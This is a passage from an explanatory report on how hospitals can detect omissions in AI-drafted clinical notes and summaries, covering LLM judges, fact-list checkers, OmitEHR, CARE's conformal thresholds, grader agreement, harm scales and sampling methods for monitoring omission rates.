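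The results for single notes were much worse. The design with the best paired score on omissions flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The two designs that gave a yes/no answer on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean notes.

The same judge was far better at detecting false statements. On MEDEC, a separate collection of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians, it found 51.3% of the faulty texts at a 10% false alarm rate. These texts came without a source, so the judge had to recognise the errors from medical knowledge alone.

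### Why an open question fails

When a draft omits something, the judge has no words to compare with the transcript. AbsenceBench (Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine. As Fox and colleagues describe it, models received an original document and an edited version side by side. They were graded by F1 score, which combines how many edits a model finds with how many of its answers are right. The models scored 86.2% to 99.5% on insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions.

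Fu and colleagues attribute this to attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on relevant parts of its input, because a gap leaves the model nothing to attend to. When the researchers put a placeholder wherever they had deleted something, the models recovered much of the lost performance. A hospital can't add placeholders to a draft this way, because it would have to know where the gaps were.

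Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem in clinical notes either. The researchers' company commercially uses a judge whose prompt included a line stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting the line lowered the share of omissions the judge found from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts. The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, but the improvements disappeared on consultations it hadn't used.

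These results depend partly on the model and its settings. The researchers had the eight designs answer without reasoning first, to match the time and money that companies usually spend on such checks. When they let one design reason at length, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a subset of the benchmark. A model from Google's Gemini family, given one of the same prompts, found 19% to 21% of omissions with false alarms below 4%. So a stronger judge may do better than chance with an open question, although the Gemini model was still much better at finding added or altered content than omissions.

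### Listing the facts first

The most helpful change was replacing the question "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts. Suppose the draft of Reed's note reads: "Painful knee. Takes pantoprazole for heartburn. Plan: paracetamol." A judge given only the open question finds support for all three statements in the transcript. The note looks like a reasonable record of a short visit about a knee, so it might score 9 out of 10 and pass.

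The alternative takes four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically relevant facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second check removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how much each fact matters.
3. For each remaining fact, a model answers whether the note contains it.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

For Reed's visit, part of the result might look like this.

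| Fact in the transcript | Grade | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Painful knee | Critical | Yes |
| Takes pantoprazole for heartburn | Supporting | Yes |
| Aspirin once made her throat swell | Critical | No |
| Doctor suggested naproxen, then withdrew it | Supporting | No |
| Doctor recommended paracetamol | Critical | Yes |
| Sister has had a stomach ulcer | Peripheral | No |

The software flags the note and names the aspirin reaction as the reason. A reviewer can check this against the transcript in seconds. The swollen knee isn't on the list because nobody mentioned it aloud, so this method can't find every gap in a record. The method also depends on grading how critical each fact is, and models often disagree about those grades.

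Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact found more omissions than flagging notes that contained a low share of the listed facts. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, the first method found 20.6% of omissions and the second found 7.6%. The lists averaged about 38 facts, so one missing fact changes the share by less than three percentage points. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On the full benchmark, flagging missing supporting facts as well raised detection to 59.0% but also flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

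The researchers compared several judges on 131 held-out omission pairs to see which part of the method caused the improvement.

| What the judge does | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Gives one overall score | 0.570 |
| Gives one overall score, with the list of facts in its prompt | 0.634 |
| Gives one overall score after reasoning at length | 0.670 |
| Has both the list and room to reason | 0.699 |
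| Checks each fact separately, without grading the facts | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786. Most of the improvement comes from making the model answer separately for each fact. Even when given the list, a judge that gave one overall score used only four different scores for all 198 notes in this part of the test.

### Two versions of the method

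Fox and colleagues tested one version that carries out the four steps as separate stages and another that uses a single long prompt GEPA had written during an earlier search. The prompt's main instruction was also to list the facts and then check each one, which suggests the procedure matters more than the exact wording. The prompt was of little use until the researchers gave the model room to reason. They then flagged every note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

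| | Separate stages | One long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 72 of 293 (24.6%) | 108 of 293 (36.9%) |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 3 of 112 (2.7%) | 7 of 112 (6.2%) |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Reported cost per note | 45 cents | About 5 cents |
| What the reviewer sees | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation | A score |

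Suppose a hospital ran each version on 1,000 drafts, 180 of which had an important omission. At the benchmark's rates, the separate stages would flag about 66 drafts, 44 of them correctly, and miss about 136 drafts with omissions. The long prompt would flag about 117, 66 of them correctly, and miss about 114. It would find more omissions, but the reviewer would have to reread each flagged note against its transcript to find what was missing.

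Lowering the long prompt's threshold by one point to reduce false alarms cut detection from 36.9% to 14.3%, because most of the faulty notes it caught had scored exactly 9. The two versions caught different notes, so a hospital might find more by running both, though the researchers haven't tested a combined system.

Another weakness of the separate stages is that they check only for missing facts. If Reed's note also included an ulcer she never had, nothing on the list would reveal the mistake. When the researchers scored notes by the share of facts they contained, paired discrimination on added or altered content was only 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the long prompt. A hospital that used the separate stages would need another judge to look for hallucinations.

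### When the fact appears elsewhere in the note

Both versions usually miss an omission when the note leaves a fact out of its proper place but mentions it elsewhere. For example, Reed's allergy section is blank, but the plan mentions her aspirin reaction, so the note passes a check for whether it mentions the reaction. Of the benchmark's 293 notes with omissions, 57 are of this kind. The separate stages flagged none of them, and the long prompt flagged four.

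These notes have lost less information than the others, and it is debatable whether they are faulty. In 37 of the 61 such pairs in the whole collection, the surviving mention was in the assessment and plan, where a careful reader would probably see it. But in 55 of the 61, it was under a different heading from the missing mention. An emergency doctor who looks only at the allergy section would miss it, as would software that copies only that section.

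If these 57 notes don't count as faulty, the detection rates rise to 31% for the separate stages and 44% for the long prompt. If they do, a checker has to determine whether and where the note records each fact. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

### Notes from commercial scribes

The planted errors are tidier than real ones, so the researchers also ran both versions on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. Their earlier audit had confirmed an omission in 87 and found no confirmed error in the other 174.

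Both versions flagged far more notes than they had on the benchmark. The version with separate stages flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others. The long-prompt version flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the audit's criteria for an error were strict. But a hospital that installed the long prompt with its original threshold would have to review nearly half of its apparently sound notes.

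The researchers then used the commercial notes to choose a new threshold for the long prompt. With that threshold, it found 32.2% of the confirmed omissions at a false alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight original designs, with its threshold unchanged, found 29.9% at a false alarm rate of 9.8%. The long prompt's advantage is much smaller than on the planted errors, and it comes mostly from fewer false alarms. The researchers didn't adjust the version with separate stages in the same way, so nobody knows how well it would do at a tolerable false alarm rate.

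One result for the separate stages was encouraging. They flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of these they identified the same missing fact as the audit. A text-matching program made that comparison, so the figure is approximate. A hospital would have to test either version on its own notes before using it, including some notes that people have carefully checked and found complete.

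### How much to trust the benchmark

Employees of Composo, which sells software for evaluating AI systems, created the benchmark and designed the version with separate stages. They have released the benchmark, prompts and judges' answers, so others can repeat most of the work. They also reported that Composo's own judge did badly, with a paired score of 0.518 on omissions.

The checker lists facts from transcripts, which is also how the researchers made the answer key, so it may have an unfair advantage. In response, they point to a simpler fact-listing checker with different prompts, which scored 0.801 on the omission pairs they had set aside. On the same pairs, their own checker scored 0.786 without the step that audits and grades the facts, and 0.762 with it. They also tested the extraction method on invented consultations whose writers had listed the facts beforehand, and it recovered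 646 of the 650 facts.

This evidence makes it less likely that the advantage is an artefact, but it doesn't show whether clinicians would consider the removed facts real faults. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the separate stages and an ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the separate stages every time, without knowing which judge had given which answer. But the physician was one of the authors, and ten notes is a small sample. No outside clinician has checked the judges' answers on the benchmark.

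Independent work supports the finding that open questions work badly. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could recognise incomplete answers from medical chatbots. When an incomplete answer and a complete one were chosen at random, rather than as twins, the probability that a judge would rate the incomplete one lower ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is again chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all answers.

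More detailed scoring instructions and worked examples changed how many answers the judges flagged but didn't help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. A model with extra biomedical training was no better. Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they identified the same main omission less than a quarter of the time, and in 30.2% of cases the problems they identified were entirely different. A hospital would miss this if it measured only how often its judge and clinicians gave the same verdict. The study evaluated chatbot answers rather than visit notes, and it didn't test fact lists built from transcripts.

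These results can be reconciled with the ICC of 0.818 for the automated PDSQI-9 because the two kinds of study tested different abilities. The Wisconsin summaries ranged from good to deliberately bad, and the ICC measured whether the judge and the physicians ranked them similarly on several qualities. The benchmark tested whether judges could notice one missing fact in an otherwise sound note. A judge that ranks summaries much as physicians do could still miss such an omission. The automated PDSQI-9 may therefore help a hospital notice that its summaries have become generally worse, but its published results give little reason to rely on it to find a missing allergy. The benchmark didn't include the PDSQI-9 judge, so a direct test would be useful.

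Listing facts also has support outside Composo. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from an industry coalition on health AI, recommends extracting claims from a reference summary and checking the AI's summary against them. Someone has to write that reference, and clinicians' notes also contain omissions and errors. Building the list from the transcript avoids copying those mistakes into it.

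### Checking replies against earlier replies

A list of facts from the source is less useful for replies to patients, because a good reply often contains things that the patient's message doesn't. The woman in the Dartmouth example who wrote about nausea didn't mention pregnancy, so nothing in her message would have prompted a checker to look for a question about it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried giving the judge clinicians' replies to similar messages.

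Their system uses an archive of 146,681 exchanges from Stanford Health Care. It converts each patient's message into a list of 768 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each new draft, the system searches for earlier messages to the same physician, department and specialty, and selects up to five that most resemble the patient's new message. The judge then receives those messages, their replies, the new message, the draft and information from the patient's record. It first determines whether the draft contains an error and, if so, selects from 59 error codes.

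The search itself worked well. A physician reviewed the results for 56 messages and found the retrieved examples helpful in about 86% of cases.

The researchers then compared the judge's error codes with one physician's codes on 100 drafts.

| | Without earlier replies | With earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with exactly the same codes as the physician's | 33 | 50 |
| Physician's error codes that the judge also found | 30 of 102 (29%) | 59 of 102 (58%) |
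| Judge's error codes that the physician had also given | 30 of 132 (23%) | 59 of 134 (44%) |
| F1 score | 0.256 | 0.500 |

Giving the judge earlier replies roughly doubled the share of errors it identified, without adding many false ones. But the physician still hadn't given more than half of the codes that the judge assigned. The count of exact matches includes drafts in which neither found an error, so it measures error detection less well than the other rows do. The physician found at least one error in 57 drafts, while the judge with earlier replies flagged only 36. Only one physician labelled the drafts, so some disagreements may be matters of opinion.

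Like a fact list, earlier replies may help by giving the judge something specific to look for. If clinicians answering five similar messages about nausea had asked about pregnancy, a draft without that question would stand out. But the figures above cover all kinds of error, so they don't show how much the method helps with omissions.

The archive could also lead the judge to accept a common mistake. The researchers kept only exchanges in which the patient's message already had an AI draft, so some of the clinicians' replies may be AI text sent with few changes. If clinicians regularly overlooked the same omission, the earlier replies would all share it, and a new draft with that omission would look normal.

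Rare emergencies, such as the child with diabetic ketoacidosis in Biro's simulation, pose a similar problem. Most earlier messages about a vomiting child probably involved a stomach virus, so the five retrieved replies might make the draft's advice about stomach viruses look correct.

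## How can a checker tell which missing facts matter?

A good summary leaves out most of the chart, so a checker that flagged every missing fact would be useless. Lin and colleagues used a language model to compare the notes from 5,000 hospital stays with the summaries clinicians wrote. The notes averaged about 580 sentences per stay, and the summaries directly stated the content of only 5.9% of those sentences. Another 30.5% were related to something in the summary but contained details it left out. The remaining 63.5% had no counterpart in the summary.

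A checker has to judge two things about each fact. Salience is how likely a clinician is to think the fact belongs in the document, and coverage is whether the fact appears in the draft. An omission is a salient fact missing from the draft, such as Anna Reed's reaction to aspirin. Her sister's ulcer isn't salient, so leaving it out is not an omission.

Judging whether a missing fact matters is usually harder than detecting that it is missing. Lin and colleagues asked two clinicians to review possible omissions that software had flagged, and at least one clinician rejected 179 of them. The clinicians called 146 of these unimportant and said that 66 were already in the summary, with some overlap.

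### Getting graders to agree

A simple percentage of agreement can hide large disagreements between two people or models about what matters. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026), a study of texts outside medicine, found that about 90% of statements weren't salient. If two annotators each marked a random 10% as salient, they would agree on 82% of statements, almost always because neither had marked them.

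Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two random annotators would score 0 despite agreeing 82% of the time.

Fox and colleagues had two language models grade how much it would matter if a note got each of 171 details wrong. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but they would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.177. The disagreement was mostly in one direction. One model graded 52 details "supporting", and the other graded 37 of those "critical".

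The researchers then wrote a rubric for grading how much an error would matter to the patient or the next clinician to read the note. An error is critical if it could plausibly change treatment, delay care or create a safety risk. Examples include a missing drug allergy, a missing working diagnosis and a wrong dose. Graders must judge the consequences of an error, not how dramatic the topic sounds.

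With the rubric, kappa rose to 0.662. That comparison overstates the rubric's effect, because the second test used a different pair of models and 683 details. When the researchers applied the rubric in the harder original design, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, so most of the improvement seems to come from the rubric.

Agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. The rubric also made the models stricter. One model graded 64% of a set of details as critical with the rubric, compared with 51% without it. Two clinicians later used the rubric to grade 32 errors from the researchers' audit of commercial scribes. They matched the audit's existing grades on 25 errors and were never more than one grade away. But one of the clinicians was an author of the study, and 32 errors are too few to show whether the rubric is too strict or too lenient.

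### The UC Davis harm scale

The UC Davis physicians used a scale from 0 (negligible risk to the patient, physician or health system) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm), and used their own judgement for the grades in between. The table gives an example of each grade from Taylor and colleagues. Their list has no omissions at grades 0 and 2, so those two examples are commission errors.

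| Grade | Example | Drafts with an omission of this grade | Drafts with an omission of this grade or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Added advice on substance abuse that the clinician hadn't given | None | 18.0% |
| 1 | Left out the patient's use of a supplement | 28 | 18.0% |
| 2 | Reported an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram | 17 | 10.1% |
| 3 | Left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living | 12 | 5.3% |
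| 4 | Left out weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication | 4 | 2.0% |
| 5 | Left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed | 3 | 0.8% |

Depending on the cut-off it chooses, a hospital could report an omission rate of 18%, 10%, 5% or 2% from the same 356 drafts (last column).

Grades from different scales aren't interchangeable either. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) also uses a scale from 0 to 5, to grade the gaps that software prompts clinicians to fill. It puts a wrong dose at 4, which it defines as affecting correctness but not safety. A UC Davis physician also graded a wrong dose 4, but on the scale used there, 4 meant a risk of serious harm. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings were subjective and that other hospitals would need to calibrate the scale locally. The easiest way is probably for several clinicians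 to grade the same 50 or so errors, discuss the differences and add the agreed examples to the scale.

### Would losing the fact change the diagnosis?

Clinicians can't grade every missing fact in thousands of drafts, so researchers have tried to automate the judgement. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, measured a fact's importance by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. Their method checks the part of a visit note that records the patient's history, and a language model (GPT-4 in their tests) carries out each step:

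1. It lists the facts in the conversation and up to ten diagnoses that could explain the patient's problem.
2. It identifies the facts that the summary leaves out, wholly or in part.
3. It grades each fact's importance to the diagnoses: 1 for critical, 0.5 for important and 0.1 for anything else.
4. It groups the facts that support or contradict each diagnosis by the bodily process they point to, such as inflammation.

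The fourth step gives more weight to facts that are the only clue to something. If a group contains |*S*| facts, each gets a uniqueness score of 1/|*S*|. Swelling and pain at the same joint both suggest inflammation, so each scores 0.5, because a summary that omits one still has the other. A fact alone in its group scores 1. A fact can be in more than one group, and the penalty for omitting it is its highest score. The summary's total is the sum of these penalties.

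In one example, a 49-year-old woman called Stephanie complains of tiredness and dizziness. The summary leaves out her low haemoglobin (scored 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness (0.1 each), for a total of 1.8. The low haemoglobin could explain her tiredness. The trip would also score 1 if Lyme disease were a possible diagnosis and the trip were the only fact pointing to it.

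Three doctors checked 330 of the method's judgements. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how important it was. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw the model's importance grade before giving their own.

A bigger weakness is that some facts affect treatment but not diagnosis. Reed's reaction to aspirin doesn't help explain why her knee hurts, so it would probably score 0.1 under this method, the same as Stephanie's cheeseburgers. A hospital could add a second question about whether losing the fact would make a treatment unsafe, but Schumacher and colleagues didn't test one.

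### Would a clinician have written it down?

OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues built at Stanford, uses clinicians' past writing to learn which facts matter. Hospitals have years of discharge summaries from before language models were common, and each one shows which facts a clinician chose to include.

To turn those choices into training data, the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare every sentence in a patient's notes with the clinician's account of the hospital stay. It scored a sentence 2 if the account stated the same fact, 1 if the sentence was related to something in the account but added detail, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a much smaller model to predict which sentences would score 1 or 2. The smaller model uses each sentence's wording, its position in the notes, how often it recurs and the sentences around it. It can estimate what a clinician would include in a new patient's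 summary before anyone has written one.

The rule for flagging omissions is

*O*(*B*) = TopK(*S*; *f*_sal) ∩ {*s* ∈ *S* : *f*_cov(*s*, *B*) = 0}

Here *S* is the set of sentences in the notes and *B* is the AI-written summary. The function *f*_sal gives each sentence's predicted salience, and TopK keeps the *K* highest-scoring sentences. The function *f*_cov gives a sentence's coverage on the same scale from 0 to 2. The flagged set *O*(*B*) contains the sentences that are among the *K* most salient and have no counterpart in the summary.

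Lin and colleagues set *K* to 100. In their test on 25 hospital stays, a quarter of the top 100 sentences had no counterpart in the summary, so the system had about 25 possible omissions per stay to rank.

OmitEHR needs a large language model only for the coverage check, which involves at most 100 sentences, however long the chart is. Checking a summary took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the model. Having the same model also judge the salience of every sentence cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much. A hospital that produced 1,000 summaries a month would pay $30 to $130 a month to check them all with OmitEHR.

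In the review of these 25 stays described earlier, the two clinicians also judged ten flags per summary from a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to score the importance of every sentence. They didn't know which system had produced each list.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini scores every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Omissions per summary that both clinicians confirmed | 2.8 | 0.7 |
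| Flags that both clinicians rejected, out of 250 | 109 | 167 |
| Top-ranked flags that at least one clinician confirmed | 48% | 52% |
| Kappa between the two clinicians | 0.43 | 0.18 |

OmitEHR did better overall, though not on the single top-ranked flag. Agreement between clinicians, measured by kappa, was low, so the number of omissions depends heavily on whether one clinician's opinion is enough to count one. The review also included no decoys (facts that the summary did contain or that plainly didn't matter), so it can't show how readily the clinicians would have confirmed any flag they were shown. Each flag came with a short AI-written explanation of its context, which may have made the missing fact seem more important.

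Nobody knows what share of all omissions OmitEHR finds, because measuring that would require clinicians to read entire charts. The limit of 100 sentences must exclude some omissions. If both 1s and 2s count as salient, the average stay in the test set had about 219 salient sentences, and the top 100 contained 52% of them on average. For a version trained to predict only the 2s, the top 100 contained 79% of those.

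### When clinicians' own summaries are incomplete

Past summaries are an imperfect source for a checker to learn from because clinicians also omit facts, as Fox and colleagues found in visit notes. Hospital summaries may be more or less complete than visit notes, but they probably leave things out too.

Occasional omissions shouldn't do much damage. If one doctor in 50 forgets to mention a new blood thinner, the model can still learn from the other 49 summaries that blood thinners matter. Habitual omissions are a bigger problem. If a hospital's doctors rarely mention test results that are still pending at discharge, the model will learn that pending results don't matter and will fail to flag them in the hospital where readers most need the reminder. A hospital could protect against this with a list of facts that it always treats as important, such as allergies and pending results, whatever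 the model predicts.

The training labels, which came from GPT-5-mini, are also imperfect. On 300 sentences, two clinicians agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65, but with GPT-5-mini at only 0.45 and 0.41. OmitEHR predicted GPT-5-mini's labels better than a language model that judges salience directly, but the researchers had trained it to do that. Against the clinicians' labels, the language model ranked a salient sentence above a non-salient one 86% of the time and OmitEHR 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. OmitEHR's clearest advantages are therefore its cost and its results in the blinded review.

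### What CARE guarantees

Both methods so far produce scores or rankings, and someone still has to choose a cutoff. In the experiment described earlier, flags from CARE, the system by Bedi and colleagues, helped clinicians find more omissions. CARE sets its thresholds so that the share of errors it misses stays below a chosen limit.

CARE starts with a sample of documents in which GPT-5 has labelled the errors, using a human-written summary as a guide to what matters. A cheaper model then scores each sentence five times without seeing that summary, and CARE averages the scores. Comparing the scores with the labels shows how many errors each threshold would miss.

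For hallucinations, CARE uses a method called conformal risk control. It limits the chance that a summary contains at least one hallucination that the system hasn't flagged. With *n* labelled documents and a limit of α, CARE chooses the threshold that flags the fewest sentences while satisfying

(number of documents with an unflagged hallucination + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 86 documents and a limit of 15%, at most 12 may contain an unflagged hallucination. The extra 1 in the numerator is there in case the next document contains one too.

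CARE needs two thresholds for omissions because it shows the reviewer only sentences that score high enough on importance and also seem to be missing from the summary. Bedi and colleagues set both at once with a related method, Learn-Then-Test. It tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the pair at which the reviewer sees everything, and stops when the labelled documents can no longer rule out a loss above the limit. CARE then uses the passing pair that gives the reviewer the least to read.

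Setting the importance and coverage thresholds separately doesn't keep missed omissions within the 15% limit. When the researchers set the importance threshold first and then added one for coverage, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%.

For omissions, CARE limits the loss, which is the share of a document's omissions that it fails to show. The loss is 10% if CARE shows 18 of a summary's 20 omissions, and 100% if it misses a summary's only omission. CARE guarantees with 95% confidence that the average loss over future documents is at most 15%. The 95% means that at most one labelled sample in 20 would lead to thresholds that break this limit.

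The guarantee assumes that the labelled and future documents are independent draws from the same population, and it defines omissions by GPT-5's labels. It holds even if the cheaper model's scores are poor, but CARE then has to flag far more sentences to stay within the limit. With one small model, CARE met the hallucination limit only by flagging every sentence in every summary.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because a summary without omissions counts as a loss of zero. Suppose a hospital counts only omissions of grade 2 or higher on the UC Davis scale, which occurred in about 10% of the pilot's drafts. A checker that never flagged anything would have a loss of 100% on those drafts and zero on the rest, so its average loss would be about 10%, well within the limit. A hospital could avoid this by averaging only over drafts that contain an omission.

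### How much would a reviewer have to read?

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE with a 15% limit on summaries of five kinds of document.

| Source | Sentences shown to the reviewer | Omissions shown | Average loss | Summaries with at least one omission not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit transcripts | 15 of 52 | 89% | 5.7% | 12% |
| Hospital notes, public collection | 71 of 115 | 90% | 10.4% | 63% |
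| Radiology findings | 2 of 8 | 90% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Hospital notes, private collection | 236 of 359 | 91% | 9.1% | 94% |
| Biomedical articles | 122 of 169 | 92% | 7.4% | 56% |

The average loss stayed within the limit for all five. But for long hospital records, the reviewer would have to read about two thirds of the source, and 94% of the summaries would still have at least one omission that CARE hadn't shown. Most of what the reviewer read wouldn't be an omission either. In the experiment with clinicians, which used an earlier version of CARE, only 18% of the sentences it flagged were omissions by GPT-5's labels, compared with 15% of the clinicians' own highlights.

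CARE looks more practical for visit notes, where the reviewer would read 15 sentences of the transcript. Running it cost about 3 cents per visit, compared with 87 cents for the longest hospital records. Most of the cost came from using a language model to score the importance of every sentence.

CARE also counts every omission equally. If a summary leaves out an allergy and nine minor details, and CARE shows the nine details but not the allergy, the loss is only 10%. Bedi and colleagues explain that the method could give serious omissions more weight, but that their data had no clinically validated severity grades. A written rubric like Fox and colleagues' might supply these grades once more clinicians have tested it.

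### When physicians disagree with the labels

Limiting the omissions that GPT-5 recognises is useful only if physicians recognise roughly the same ones. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students and other trainees mark which sentences in 1,300 exam-style cases were relevant to the question. Four language models matched their choices only 45% to 66% of the time. The models sometimes marked an irrelevant but extreme laboratory value as relevant, or missed a subtle clue.

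This evidence is weaker than it looks for current tools. The models are old, and they were tested on exam questions, which have one correct answer, whereas a chart summary has many uses. The researchers also asked only one model which sentences were relevant. For the other three, they estimated which sentences had most influenced each model's answer.

Newer models seem to agree more closely with clinicians. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians label omissions in some of the documents GPT-5 labeled. For the public collection of hospital notes, the F1 score between GPT-5 and the clinicians averaged 0.80, compared with 0.85 between the two clinicians. For visit transcripts, the scores were 0.66 and 0.72.

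Whether CARE met its limit could depend on which clinician's labels were used. On 15 visits, its average loss was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's. The two clinicians marked 27 and 31 sentences as omissions but agreed on only 21. Fifteen visits are too few to estimate the loss precisely. A hospital could set the thresholds using its own clinicians' labels, but it would first have to settle their disagreements.

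### When the patients or the tool change

The guarantee no longer applies once drift makes new documents differ from the labelled sample. To see how the thresholds might perform in that case, Bedi and colleagues applied the omission thresholds from each of their five collections to the other four. The average loss stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 combinations and reached 15.5% in the last. These thresholds were cautious enough to leave some room for error. The hallucination thresholds were less robust. When the researchers set them on short records from the private hospital collection and applied them to long ones, 17.5% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination.

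The researchers also replaced the model that wrote the summaries, which is closer to what happens when a supplier updates a scribe. But they set new thresholds for each model, so the results don't show how the old thresholds would have performed on a new model. The right thresholds can change a lot. To meet the same hallucination limit for visit notes, CARE had to flag 14% of the original model's sentences and 62% of GPT-5's.

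The safe course is to label a new sample after every major update. Certifying any omission threshold at these settings requires at least 19 documents. With fewer, a checker with a true average loss of 15% could get through the sample without a single miss more than 5% of the time. A sample of 50 to 100 documents leaves the reviewer much less to read. Computing costs about $12 per 100 documents for the public hospital notes and $114 per 100 for the longest records.

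Human-written summaries may be harder to obtain. GPT-5 needs them to label the sample, and OmitEHR needs them to learn which missing facts matter. Once most doctors start from an AI draft, new summaries may leave out the same facts the tool usually does, which is also the problem with the archive of replies to patients. To keep such a checker up to date, a hospital could ask clinicians to write a small random share of summaries without a draft.

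## How would a monitor notice that omissions are becoming more common?

A hospital can notice a rise by counting omissions in a representative sample of notes every month, always by the same method, and plotting the results. This can be slow because the counts also vary by chance. If the share of notes with an important omission rose from 18% to 24%, reviewers who never miss an omission would have to check about 720 notes from before the rise and 720 from after it to have a good chance of noticing. The better of the two AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested would need about 5,100 notes from each period, because it misses most omissions and flags some notes that have no important omission.

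### Choosing which notes to review

In a random sample, every note has the same chance of selection, so the omission rate in the sample estimates the rate in all notes. If *r* is the rate found in *n* notes, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). In the UC Davis pilot, physicians reported omissions in 18% of 356 drafts, which gives a margin of about 4 percentage points.

That margin accounts only for chance variation. Taylor and colleagues had physicians rate their own drafts, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for omissions they overlooked. The margin also assumes that the drafts are independent, but drafts from the same physician tend to be similar. With *m* drafts per physician and a correlation of ρ between them, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). With about 12 drafts per physician, a correlation of only 0.05 would widen it from 4 points to 5. A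 hospital can limit this widening by sampling a few notes from each of many clinicians.

A random sample may contain very few notes from small groups of patients. Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a separate random sample from each group, such as a specialty, a language or a version of the tool. For example, a hospital could review 100 notes from each of three groups.

| Group | Notes a month | Notes reviewed | With an omission |
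|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, in English | 8,500 | 100 | 15 |
| Neurology, in English | 1,000 | 100 | 25 |
| Any specialty, through an interpreter | 500 | 100 | 40 |

A simple random sample of 300 would have included only about 15 visits with an interpreter, too few to show that these notes are much worse. To estimate the overall omission rate, the hospital has to weight each group's rate by its share of all notes, which gives 0.85 × 15% + 0.10 × 25% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 17%. Simply adding up the last column would give 80 omissions in 300 notes, or 27%, which is too high because visits with an interpreter make up a third of the sample but only a twentieth of all notes.

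Hospitals can also review the notes most likely to be faulty, such as those an AI checker has flagged. This finds more omissions per hour of review, but the share of faulty notes among them is a poor guide to the overall rate. If 18% of notes had an omission, a checker using the long prompt would flag about 12% of all notes, assuming it performed as it did on the benchmark. About 57% of the flagged notes would have an omission, compared with 13% of the unflagged notes.

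If reviewers check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged notes, they should find about 57 omissions in the flagged notes and 13 in the unflagged ones. Weighting these results by each group's share of all notes recovers the true rate of about 18%. If reviewers check only flagged notes, they can't work out the overall rate because they don't know how common omissions are in the rest. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases and analysing targeted samples separately. They also advise against showing reviewers whether the checker flagged a note, citing a mammogram study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

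### Correcting for an imperfect checker

An AI checker can read every note, but the share it flags isn't the omission rate. Let *r* be the true omission rate, *s* the checker's sensitivity and *f* its false alarm rate. The share of notes it flags is

*p* = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

On the benchmark, the long prompt had a sensitivity of 36.9% and a false alarm rate of 6.2%. The table shows how the flagged rate changes when omissions become a third more common.

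| | 18% of notes have an omission | 24% of notes have an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| Wrongly flagged | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| All flagged notes | 11.7% | 13.6% |

A rise of six points in omissions moves the flagged rate by less than two. Solving the equation for *r* turns the flagged rate back into an omission rate:

*r* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

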